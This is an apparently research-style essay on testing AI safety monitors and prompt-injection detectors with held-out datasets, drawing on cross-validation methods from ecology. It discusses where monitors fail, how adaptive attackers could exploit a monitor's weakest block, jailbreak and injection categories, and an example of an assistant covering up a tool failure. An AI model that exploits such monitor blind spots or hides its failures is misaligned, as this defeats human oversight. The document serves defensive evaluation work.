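Suppose a developer builds a monitor for AI agents. A language model reads a short instruction followed by a transcript, and a probe on that model's activations scores the transcript. The tasks come from 12 source datasets with 50 tasks each. Each of three monitored models has attempted every task eight times, sometimes harmfully, which makes 14,400 transcripts.

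The datasets belong to four task families, such as coding and office work, with three datasets in each family. They also use six tool environments, such as a terminal or an email system, with two datasets in each environment. The two datasets that share an environment come from different families. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What will be new in use | What the developer holds out together | Blocks | What training and test data still share |
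|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | One transcript and any near-duplicates | Up to 14,400 | Tasks, datasets, tools and monitored models |
| Task | All 24 attempts at a task | 600 | Datasets, tools and monitored models |
| Source dataset | All 1,200 transcripts in a dataset | 12 | Task families, tools and monitored models |
| Task family | Three datasets | 4 | Tools and monitored models |
| Tool environment | Two datasets | 6 | Task families and monitored models |
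| Monitored model | All 4,800 transcripts from one model | 3 | Tasks, datasets and tools |

Leave-one-dataset-out, the third row, is not strict enough to cover new tools. Two datasets use the terminal, so when the developer holds out one, the other stays in training. To test a new tool environment, the developer has to hold out both together.

Holding out a monitored model leaves all 600 tasks in both the training and test data. If some tasks lead every model to misbehave in the same way, the monitor can score well by recognising those tasks. The test is still fair if the next model will do the same work. If the next model will also use new tools, the developer should test on one model's transcripts in one environment and train without that model or that environment. This leaves 800 transcripts for testing and 8,000 for training. The other 5,600 share either the model or the environment with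 the test set, so the developer leaves them out of both sets, like the buffer around a test site.

The number of blocks also limits how much each test can show. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. The 14,400 transcripts provide only three cases for a claim about new monitored models, and running each model more often would not add any. If one of the models is a fine-tuned version of another, there may be fewer than three, and it would make sense to keep the two in the same block, as Roberts and colleagues did with related species.

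Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran a series of tests like this. Their detectors look for agents that have obeyed a prompt injection hidden in a tool's output. The main benchmark, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic transcripts in five domains, including banking and email, and each domain has its own tools. Holding out tasks, or the invented users and companies in the transcripts, lowered the detectors' performance only slightly. Holding out a whole domain and its tools lowered it much more and even reversed the ranking of some detectors. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52.

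A new domain in AgentDrift always brings new tools, so this split alone can't show which of the two caused the damage. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also tested hiding some tool names while keeping the domains the same. The rankings still reversed once more than about half of the tool calls involved an unknown tool. One detector had a special input for unknown tools, but every tool in its training data was known, so it never learned to use that input. A test on new tasks alone would not have revealed this problem. Hiding some tool names during training largely solved it.

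In real collections, holding out one dataset often leaves a test set that is all harmful or all harmless, so AUC is undefined. Ecologists have the same problem when a species is absent from a whole block, and Roberts and colleagues suggest combining or reshaping blocks until each test set has both classes. But combining datasets could reward a monitor for recognising which dataset an example came from. A safer option is to fix the threshold in advance, then report recall on the harmful datasets and the false positive rate on the harmless ones.

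Relationships between transcripts can also overlap so much that no clean blocks exist. A transcript might share its task with one set of examples and its prompt template with another. Buffered leave-one-out can handle this. For each test transcript, the developer removes every example that shares its task or template from the training data and retrains. This could take thousands of training runs, which is practical for a small probe but not for a large guard model.

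### Choosing the prompt, layer and threshold

The developer in the example still has to choose the instruction for the language model, the layer whose activations the probe reads, and the threshold. Three candidate instructions and eight candidate layers give 24 combinations. If the developer ran blocked cross-validation on all of them and reported the best score, that score would be too high. For example, if all 24 were equally good and their AUCs varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest AUC would be about 0.04 above its true value.

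Nested cross-validation avoids this by making every choice within the training blocks. For new tool environments, it works as follows:

1. Set one environment aside.
2. Hold out each of the other five in turn. Train a probe for each of the 24 combinations on the remaining four, and test it on the one held out.
3. Choose the combination with the best average score. Use its scores on harmless transcripts in these inner tests to set the threshold, for example at the level that 1% of them exceed.
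4. Train a new probe with that combination on all five environments, and test it once, at that threshold, on the environment set aside in step 1.

The developer repeats this for the other five environments and reports the results from step 4. The six rounds require 6 × (5 × 24 + 1) = 726 probes in total. The developer may choose different layers or instructions in different rounds, so the results measure the whole selection procedure, not a single monitor. To build the monitor for deployment, the developer runs steps 2 to 4 once more with all six environments, without the final test.

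The inner tests should use the same kind of block as the outer ones, as Schratz and colleagues recommend. With random inner splits, the developer might choose a layer because it makes the source dataset easy to recognise. The outer test would probably reveal the poor performance, but only after the developer had chosen the wrong layer.

The threshold should also be chosen using inner tests on unseen environments. Abbasi and colleagues set their thresholds on the training data, at a level that flagged 80% of the attacks there, and found that these thresholds also failed when the tools were new. Inner tests on unseen environments expose the threshold to at least some of this variation.

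Prompted monitors need this protection too, even though they aren't trained. If a developer reads a monitor's mistakes on all 12 datasets and rewrites the instruction to fix them, none of those datasets is a clean test any more. Ideally, the developer would improve the instruction using some environments and leave the transcripts from the others unread.

It is less clear how much nesting matters in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict whether a language model's answers are correct. The AUCs were almost the same for one model (0.905 nested, 0.910 ordinary), and for another the ordinary score was 0.026 lower. But the ordinary version used one fixed setting instead of the best of many, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much choosing the best setting inflates the score.

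*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra computation is usually unnecessary for choosing a classifier. That argument doesn't extend to reporting an unbiased score for the chosen classifier. Where there is enough data, a simpler way to get that score than nesting is to keep a separate test set, divided from the rest along the same lines as the blocks, and use it once. Linnenbrink and colleagues also prefer this. Baygin and colleagues add that nesting gains little if the developer fixed every choice in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

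### Where the comparison with ecology weakens

The analogy between ecology and AI monitoring is weakest at step 1. Ecologists can plot similarity against distance in kilometres and read off a minimum block size, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between tasks. A developer could use a language model to measure how similar two task descriptions are, but a different language model might give different distances, and tasks with similar wording may differ in how hard they are for a monitor. For example, descriptions of fixing a bug and hiding a backdoor in the same file could look almost identical. Developers therefore have to rely on records of where examples came from and on tests with larger and larger blocks.

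The blocks are also a less natural sample. An ecologist can see which of the Baltic Sea's fixed set of subbasins lack data, but nobody has a list of all the tool environments an agent might use. The six in the example are the ones somebody has built a dataset for, and the next one could be stranger than any of them. The average over the six tells the developer what to expect from a seventh only if the seventh is roughly similar to them.

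The most serious difference is that attackers can adapt to avoid detection, so the average over blocks may be the wrong number to report. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks in 11 datasets and 35% in the twelfth. Its average recall is 90%, but if an attacker discovers the weak spot, the monitor will miss about two in three of their attacks there. Developers should report the worst block as well as the average.

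Even the worst block contains only attacks that somebody has already recorded. To find out how well a monitor detects attackers who adapt to it, developers need to let skilled testers attack it repeatedly and see what gets through. Few published evaluations do this. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, and only one included such attackers. Their own tests did not include them.

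## What a held-out task split certifies

A monitor's score on held-out tasks is its average performance on those tasks. It predicts performance on other tasks only to the extent that they resemble the held-out ones. Ecologists disagree about what to do when a model's test cases don't resemble the cases it will be used on.

### The average, the deployment and the worst case

In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) distinguish the average that cross-validation estimates from the average that people usually want. Let T be a prediction task, f the model and L(T, f) the model's error on that task. Then:

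tested risk = average of L(T, f) over the population that the test tasks come from

deployment risk = average of L(T, f) over the population of tasks in the deployment

The two are equal if the populations are the same. Otherwise, either can be larger. Brenning and Suesse wrote about maps, where each location is a task, but the definitions don't depend on geography. For a monitor, a task could be a job an agent carries out, and the error could be the share of harmful transcripts the monitor misses.

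Neither average is the worst case, which is the monitor's performance on whichever task it handles least well. All three can be far apart. Suppose a monitor has the following recall on four kinds of task (the numbers are invented, and every task has the same number of harmful transcripts):

| Kind of task | Recall | Share of test tasks | Share of deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95% | 50% | 10% |
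| Office work | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Web browsing | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Database administration | 20% | 5% | 40% |

The monitor's average recall is 84.5% on the test tasks and 53.5% in the deployment. Recall is 20% on the worst kind of task and may be lower on some individual database tasks. The deployment average is the right number for predicting how much accidental harm the monitor will miss, but the 20% matters more if an attacker can choose the task.

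The developer also has to decide what to average over. If one task supplies half of the harmful transcripts, recall over all transcripts gives that task half the weight, while averaging the recall on each task weights all tasks equally. AUC is computed by comparing pairs of transcripts, and the two transcripts in a pair can come from different tasks. A monitor could therefore rank transcripts perfectly within every task and still have a mediocre overall AUC, if its scores tend to be higher on some tasks than on others. Overall AUC is more relevant than per-task AUC for a developer who plans to use a single threshold everywhere.

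### What a good result on unseen tasks supports

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 900 tasks chosen at random from a collection of 1,000 and measures a recall of 90% on the other 100. Because the split was random, the developer can expect a recall of about 90% on further tasks drawn from the same source in the same way.

This result alone supports no claim about tasks from outside the collection. Two monitors could give identical scores on every transcript in the collection, yet on tasks that involve a tool missing from it, one could catch all the harmful transcripts and the other none. Both would get the same results on any split of the collection, so no split can show which one the developer has. The second monitor is plausible, since the guard model that Feng and colleagues built missed almost every conversation in which the assistant covered up a tool failure.

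Without further assumptions, the most a developer can do is calculate a range. Let s be the share of deployment tasks that belong to the tested population, and a the monitor's average recall on them. Recall on the remaining tasks could be anything from 0 to 100%, so:

s × a ≤ recall in the deployment ≤ s × a + (1 − s)

If the test covers 70% of the deployment and recall there is 90%, recall in the whole deployment is between 63% and 93%, before allowing for sampling error in the 90%.

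If the test covers every kind of task in the deployment but in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct the average by reweighting. Brenning and Suesse give each test task the weight

w(T) = share of such tasks in the deployment / share of such tasks in the test

and average w(T) × L(T, f) over the test tasks. In the example with four kinds of task, each coding task gets a weight of 0.2 and each database task a weight of 8, and the weighted average recall is 53.5%, as it should be. This works only if the monitor does as well on database tasks in the deployment as on database tasks in the test, which is an assumption about the monitor and the tasks. If the test contains no database tasks at all, the formula divides by zero, and no weighting can make up for the missing data.

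Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 test tasks, only five are database tasks, and those five would carry 40% of the weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, would fall from 100 tasks to about 25.

Brenning and Suesse applied reweighting to a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities and is harder to predict there, so ordinary cross-validation mostly tested the difficult cases. When the researchers reweighted the stations to represent the whole country, the estimated error was typically 15–35% lower than with other methods. The true error is unknown, so this doesn't show that the lower estimates are right, and weighting reduced the effective sample size to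 only 63 stations. Still, ordinary cross-validation was plausibly too pessimistic here. A monitor's test could be too pessimistic for the same reason if it consists mainly of sophisticated attacks and most attacks in deployment are crude.

### Why more tasks help more than more transcripts

Even when the test tasks come from the right population, there may be too few of them. Transcripts from the same task tend to have the same outcome, because whatever makes one of them easy or hard to catch often affects the others too. Let n be the total number of transcripts, m the number per task, σ² the variance of a single outcome and ρ the correlation between outcomes within a task. If different tasks are independent of each other, then:

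variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance for independent transcripts. The second is larger than 1 because each transcript is correlated with m − 1 others. Survey statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 12 tasks with 500 harmful transcripts each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.2 = 100.8. The 6,000 transcripts therefore carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. Here are some other combinations with the same correlation:

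| Tasks | Transcripts per task | Total transcripts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 43 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 56 |
| 12 | 500 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 60 |
| 24 | 500 | 12,000 | 119 |
| 120 | 50 | 6,000 | 556 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 2,143 |

The effective number of transcripts can't exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, however many transcripts the developer collects. For 12 tasks, that limit is 60, and 50 transcripts per task already bring the effective number close to it. Spreading 6,000 transcripts over 600 tasks instead of 12 makes the effective number about 36 times as large.

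A correlation of 0.2 implies large differences between tasks. If average recall is 90%, recall on individual tasks has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the developer treated the 6,000 transcripts as independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.8 percentage points. The real margin is about 7.6 points, or slightly more after allowing for the small number of tasks. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.05, the 6,000 transcripts would be equivalent to 231 independent ones, and with 0.5 they would be equivalent to 24. Developers can estimate the correlation from how much recall varies between their own tasks, although 12 tasks will give only a rough estimate.

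The same reasoning applies at higher levels. If tasks from one source dataset resemble each other, 600 tasks from 12 datasets count as fewer than 600 independent tasks.

Developers may care less about average recall than about how many tasks the monitor fails on. Suppose they define failure in advance, for example as a recall below 80%, and the monitor passes all 12 test tasks. If it fails on a share q of all tasks in the population, the chance that 12 randomly drawn tasks include no failures is (1 − q)¹². This chance falls to 5% when

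q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

If a monitor passes all 12 held-out tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks where it fails is still about 22%. With one failure, the bound rises to about 34%. To get the bound below 5%, the monitor has to pass 59 tasks without a failure, and 299 to get below 1%. Adding transcripts to the original 12 tasks would make each pass or fail more certain, but it would not lower the 22% bound.

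The 22% bound holds only if the developer drew the 12 tasks at random from the target population. If they are just tasks that somebody had already built, the bound doesn't apply to any deployment. It also doesn't limit how badly the monitor does on the tasks where it fails, and its recall on those tasks could be zero.

The calculation also assumes a single, finished monitor and separate test tasks. Cross-validation trains a different monitor in each round, on overlapping training sets, so the results are not independent. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* that calculating confidence intervals from cross-validation is still unsolved in general.

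### The dispute over blocking

The ecologists who recommend blocking want test data to be independent of training data. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong goal. A map's accuracy is an average over every point on the map, and many of those points may be close to training data, so a test that excludes all such points does not measure the map's accuracy.

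They tested this on a region of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing map of forest biomass as the truth, so that they could calculate the real error of any model at every location. In each run they sampled 500 grid cells, each one kilometre across, trained a random forest on 28 environmental variables and estimated its error in four ways. Three were random cross-validation, cross-validation with spatial blocks, and buffered leave-one-out with a radius of 350 km. The fourth used a new random sample of 500 cells from the whole region. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of three sampling patterns:

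| Training sample | Random cross-validation | The two spatial methods | New random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Simple random sample | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Clusters | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

Buffered leave-one-out severely overestimated the error in every case. According to Wadoux and colleagues, the spatial methods probably did badly because holding out large areas removes conditions that the final model would have trained on. Random cross-validation failed on the clustered samples because every test point was close to training points, unlike most of the map.

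Wadoux and colleagues therefore recommend probability sampling, in which every location in the area has some chance of being selected for the test and the researchers know that chance for the locations they select. Standard sampling theory then gives an unbiased estimate of the average error and a valid confidence interval, without any assumptions about how similar neighbouring locations are. Some test points will fall close to training points, but about as often as points on the map in general do, so they don't distort the average.

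Part of the disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. The low R² that Ploton and colleagues found on held-out clusters in central Africa describes predictions some distance from any data, while Wadoux and colleagues want the average over the whole map, near and far. Mahoney and colleagues defend spatial cross-validation by arguing that judging a model is different from judging a map, and that blocking remains essential for models when no representative test data exist. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that nobody has explained what validating a model means, if not validating the map it produces. Naming the population of tasks would settle much of this, because how well the model predicts in regions without data and how accurate the map is on average are both reasonable questions with different answers.

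A later study by some of the same researchers weakened the case against blocking. De Bruin and colleagues compared validation methods on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, using 100 samples of each of five sampling patterns. For four of the patterns, spatial blocking again made the maps look less accurate than they were. The fifth pattern copied the layout of the central African plots, with strong clusters and large gaps. For that pattern, blocking came closest to the true accuracy, though it slightly underestimated the biomass error, while most estimates from the other methods were much too optimistic. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how large the blocks should be to reproduce the loss of accuracy from extrapolation, and that it is better to collect more data or map a smaller area.

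Probability sampling is often impossible, though. In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) write that it is hard to imagine anyone ever collecting a random worldwide sample of, for instance, soil worms. The existing data come mostly from Europe and North America, with dense clusters around well-studied sites. Researchers still have to test their maps without a random sample.

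### Matching the distances expected in use

Meyer and Pebesma's answer is to match the distances expected in use, as Linnenbrink and colleagues also recommend. With Milà and Mateu, they turned this into a method called nearest neighbour distance matching, or NNDM. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation*. It has four steps:

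1. For every location on the planned map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. For every training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. These are the distances in ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation.
3. Compare the two sets of distances. If short distances are more common in the test than on the map, remove training points near some of the test points until the two distributions match.
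4. Train and test the model once per point, using whatever training data remain for that point.

If the data are evenly spread, NNDM removes almost nothing and the test is ordinary leave-one-out. If the map covers a new region, NNDM removes large neighbourhoods and works like buffered leave-one-out. In the simulations by Milà and colleagues, ordinary and buffered leave-one-out were each reliable only in some situations, while NNDM was reliable in all of them.

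Milà (2026) gives a worked example with Spanish data in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, a guide to the software. The 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly over the country, and the model's R² was 0.91 with both ordinary leave-one-out and NNDM. The 124 stations that measure fine-particle pollution are clustered, and R² fell from 0.35 with leave-one-out to 0.19 with NNDM. NNDM removed only about four extra stations per round on average, but those were the ones near the held-out station.

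Training one model per data point is slow, so *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster version. The method groups the training points into clusters, combines the clusters into a small number of folds, and repeats this with many different numbers of clusters. It then keeps the split whose distances best match those on the map. It measures the match by the area between the two cumulative distance curves, known as the Wasserstein statistic. For 4,000 clustered points, this cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

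A good match in distance does not guarantee a good estimate. In a simulation covering the Iberian Peninsula, the quality of the match explained at least 60% of the variation in the estimates' error. In another covering Europe, it explained 28%, and kNNDM was too optimistic for strongly clustered samples. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that distances between environmental conditions may matter as well as distances in kilometres. In Brenning and Suesse's simulations, matching distances removed the bias when samples were clustered, but not when more samples came from one end of an environmental gradient along which the data became noisier. Only methods that matched both distances and conditions were nearly unbiased for every sampling pattern.

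In their 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with two more sampling patterns. In one, the training points missed parts of the region, and in the other the model had to predict for a separate area. Their kNNDM method gave reliable estimates for every pattern except the separate area. There, all the cross-validation methods, including spatial blocks, were too optimistic because the new area differed from the training data in ways that no split of that data could reproduce.

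Meyer and Pebesma identify a related limit. If all the data come from a few clusters, the clusters are far enough apart to imitate a distant deployment, but so few of them provide little independent information about performance at those distances. A set of 6,000 transcripts from 12 tasks has the same problem.

### Choosing a test for a monitor

No source applies these sampling and matching methods to AI monitors, so extending them to monitors is an analogy. The argument for probability sampling applies most directly, because it doesn't depend on distances or any theory of how tasks are related. If the deployment already exists, the developer can label a random sample of its live traffic.

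Before launch, the developer may still be able to sample the tasks. Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent on its backlog of 5,000 software tickets. The developer could draw 59 tickets at random, have testers stage sabotage attempts on each, and run the monitor on the results. If the monitor passes on all 59, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the tickets under the same kinds of attack. This result doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, because the testers chose the attacks rather than drawing them at random. It also doesn't cover tasks outside the sampled backlog, such as new ones that arise if the company later gives the agent access to its payment system.

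If nobody can sample the deployment, the developer should choose blocks about as far from the training data as the deployment will be. A developer can approximate this distance by listing what will be new. Take the earlier example of 12 datasets, six tool environments and three monitored models, and suppose the developer expects the following mix in use (again with invented numbers):

| What is new in the deployment | Share of use | Test that imitates it | Recall in that test |
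|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tasks | 60% | Hold out tasks | 92% |
| Tasks and tools | 25% | Hold out tool environments | 76% |
| Tasks, tools and the monitored model | 10% | Hold out an environment and a model together | 50% |
| A language that is absent from the data | 5% | None | Unknown |

The three tests contribute 0.60 × 92% + 0.25 × 76% + 0.10 × 50% = 79.2 percentage points. The untested language could add up to 5 more, so the estimate for the whole deployment is between about 79% and 84%. A developer who held out only tasks would have overestimated the average at 92%. The strictest test alone gives 50%, which is too low for an average but may be a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

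The range leaves out sampling error, which is larger for the stricter tests. The 76% comes from only six tool environments. Even if those six were a random sample of the environments the monitor will encounter, and it had passed in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share where it fails would be 39%.

The estimate also assumes that the expected mix is right, that new tools in the deployment will be about as hard for the monitor as the held-out ones were, and that nothing else important will change. The developer should state these assumptions with the estimate so that someone who knows the deployment can challenge them, for example by pointing out that the held-out tools were all text-based and the new one controls a web browser. When the deployment is clearly further from the training data than any available block, the results of Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that even the strictest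 test will probably be too optimistic.

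## How much random splits overstate performance on unseen datasets

Fomin's study of prompt attacks provides the most detailed measurement of how far a safety monitor's scores fall on an unseen dataset. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play or other tricks to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones are mostly business emails, questions and everyday instructions. The study merged two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, which left 17 blocks to hold out.

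For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message, then trained a linear probe to separate malicious from harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in random five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When each dataset was held out in turn (leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO), the AUC fell to 0.912.

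An official test set was no harder than a random split here, because it comes from the same source as the training set and has the same formats and collection methods. It is therefore not independent evidence, even though the dataset's publisher set it aside in advance.

The drop was similar or larger on three other models:

| Model | AUC, random cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
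| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points (hundredths of AUC), although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin used the layer with the best LODO accuracy, so those models' LODO scores are probably slightly too high. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, had a LODO AUC of 0.910, no better than that of Llama-3.1-8B.

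The published 95% confidence interval around 0.912 is less than half a point wide. That is far too narrow for a claim about new datasets, because the calculation treats 105,000 prompts from only 17 datasets as independent.

### What the overall AUC hides

The drop varied widely between datasets. For the six with official test sets, Fomin compared the probe's accuracy on the test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

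| Dataset | Contents | Official test set | Whole dataset unseen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password-extraction attempts | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
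| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each source, so small gaps mean little, especially for Deepset, whose official test set has only 116 prompts. The large gaps would matter in practice. On Enron, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On Mosscap, the share of attacks the probe missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

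Results on the other datasets were just as uneven. The probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Its accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%, well below the 95% it would have scored by labelling every prompt malicious. But it caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which places injections in the results of tool calls, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

The pooled AUC was 0.912, but within single unseen datasets AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. Pooled AUC compares every attack with every harmless input, and based on the published dataset sizes, only about 2% of these pairs come from the same dataset. Many of the other pairs are easy to separate, such as a password-extraction attempt and a trivia question. A deployed monitor usually has to separate attacks from harmless inputs of the same kind, such as two emails to the same assistant.

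The LODO probes had poor recall at strict thresholds. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of prompts in the all-harmless datasets, the probes caught 20.5% of injections hidden in outside content and 11.5% of password-extraction attempts. When the threshold flagged 3.0% of those harmless prompts, the probes caught 60.4% and 54.1%.

Even so, the probe compared fairly well with existing tools. At the same 3.0% false positive rate, Meta's guard model LlamaGuard caught only 27.4% of the hidden injections, though it caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, compared with the probe's 63.9%. A large gap between a monitor's scores on random splits and on unseen datasets shows that the random-split score was misleading, but the monitor may still be the best one available.

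*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) extended the test to 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Its linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.998 in random cross-validation. Under LODO, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.796 on the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 97.4% in random cross-validation but averaged 38.9% on those seven datasets. The 38.9% is optimistic, because the researchers reset the threshold for each unseen dataset using its own labels, which a developer would not have for new traffic. The study is not an independent replication, since Fomin is a co-author and many of the datasets are the same.

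Pooling can also make a monitor look worse. One of David and colleagues' probes, which learns how much weight to give each token, had an average AUC of 0.918 when the seven datasets were evaluated separately but 0.810 when they were pooled, because its scores were not comparable across datasets.

The best monitor also depended on the dataset. MultiMax, a probe that builds its score from the highest values across the tokens, had the best overall accuracy under LODO (82.1%). But it caught only 6.6% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the simple linear probe caught all of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) likewise found no detector that was best in every test.

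### Why a prompt's source predicts its label

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. A monitor can label prompts from those 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

Fomin's classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy when it used the activations directly, compared with 5.6% for a simple baseline. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given prompt. Researchers use these features because each ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or email formatting.

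The 96.6% shows that information about the source is available, but not that the probe relies on it. Emails and trivia questions have different subjects, and any good representation would separate them. To look for reliance, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention ratio is:

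r_j = the smallest value of w_j(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and leaving out each of three datasets in turn changes it to 1.8, 1.9 and 0.2. The ratios to the full weight are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1, and the retention ratio is the smallest of these, 0.1. Nearly all of the feature's weight came from the third dataset. Fomin flagged features with a retention ratio below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B.

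Some of the flagged features did little to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, but six of the 14 flagged on Llama looked useful for telling them apart. One of the six was active mostly on malicious prompts, yet it kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. A developer who checked only whether a feature was more common in attacks would not have flagged it.

The share of flagged features depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A feature can also have a low ratio even if it detects real attacks. If nearly all the password-extraction attempts are in one dataset, a feature that genuinely detects them will lose much of its weight without that dataset. Mosscap, the password dataset, accounted for six of the flagged features on Llama.

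Removing the flagged features lowered the average AUC within unseen mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap either, since its weighted average was 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

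Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making a model work on sources absent from its training data, using Gemma-3-27B for the last one in the table and Llama-3.1-8B for the rest.

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
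| Weight each prompt by 1 / the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

The 8.4-point gap on Llama is in AUC and these changes are apparently in accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, no remedy came close to closing the gap. The first remedy gave unstable results across training runs, and Fomin did not tune any of them exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

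The most informative failure was the attempt to remove 16 directions, which lowered accuracy, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. If the original 16 had carried only irrelevant information about the source, removing them should have helped or made no difference. Information about the source and about harm seem to overlap in the activations, so deleting one damages the other. The changes on single datasets were far larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of attacks sent by email, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

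A later technique produced a larger gain than any of the seven remedies. David and colleagues added a short, fixed, neutral text after the user's message and had the probe read the activations at the end of that text. They designed this to cope with typing errors, but it also raised the linear probe's accuracy on unseen datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%, and its average recall at 1% false positives from 38.9% to 47.2%. At that false positive rate, the probe still misses more than half of the attacks on average.

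### Gaps for other monitors

Other studies compare easy and hard tests of the same kind of monitor, but they differ widely in what they hold out, and the smallest unit is a cluster of duplicates. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment that should have found no difference between two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data. Random cross-validation still gave a probe an AUC close to 1.0, because identical activations appeared in both training and test folds. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed the leak.

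Splitting the data by larger units can still make little difference if the test stays within one dataset. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The dataset has several questions about each of many scientists. One detector's AUC was 0.917 with a random split and 0.908 when all the questions about a scientist were on the same side of the split.

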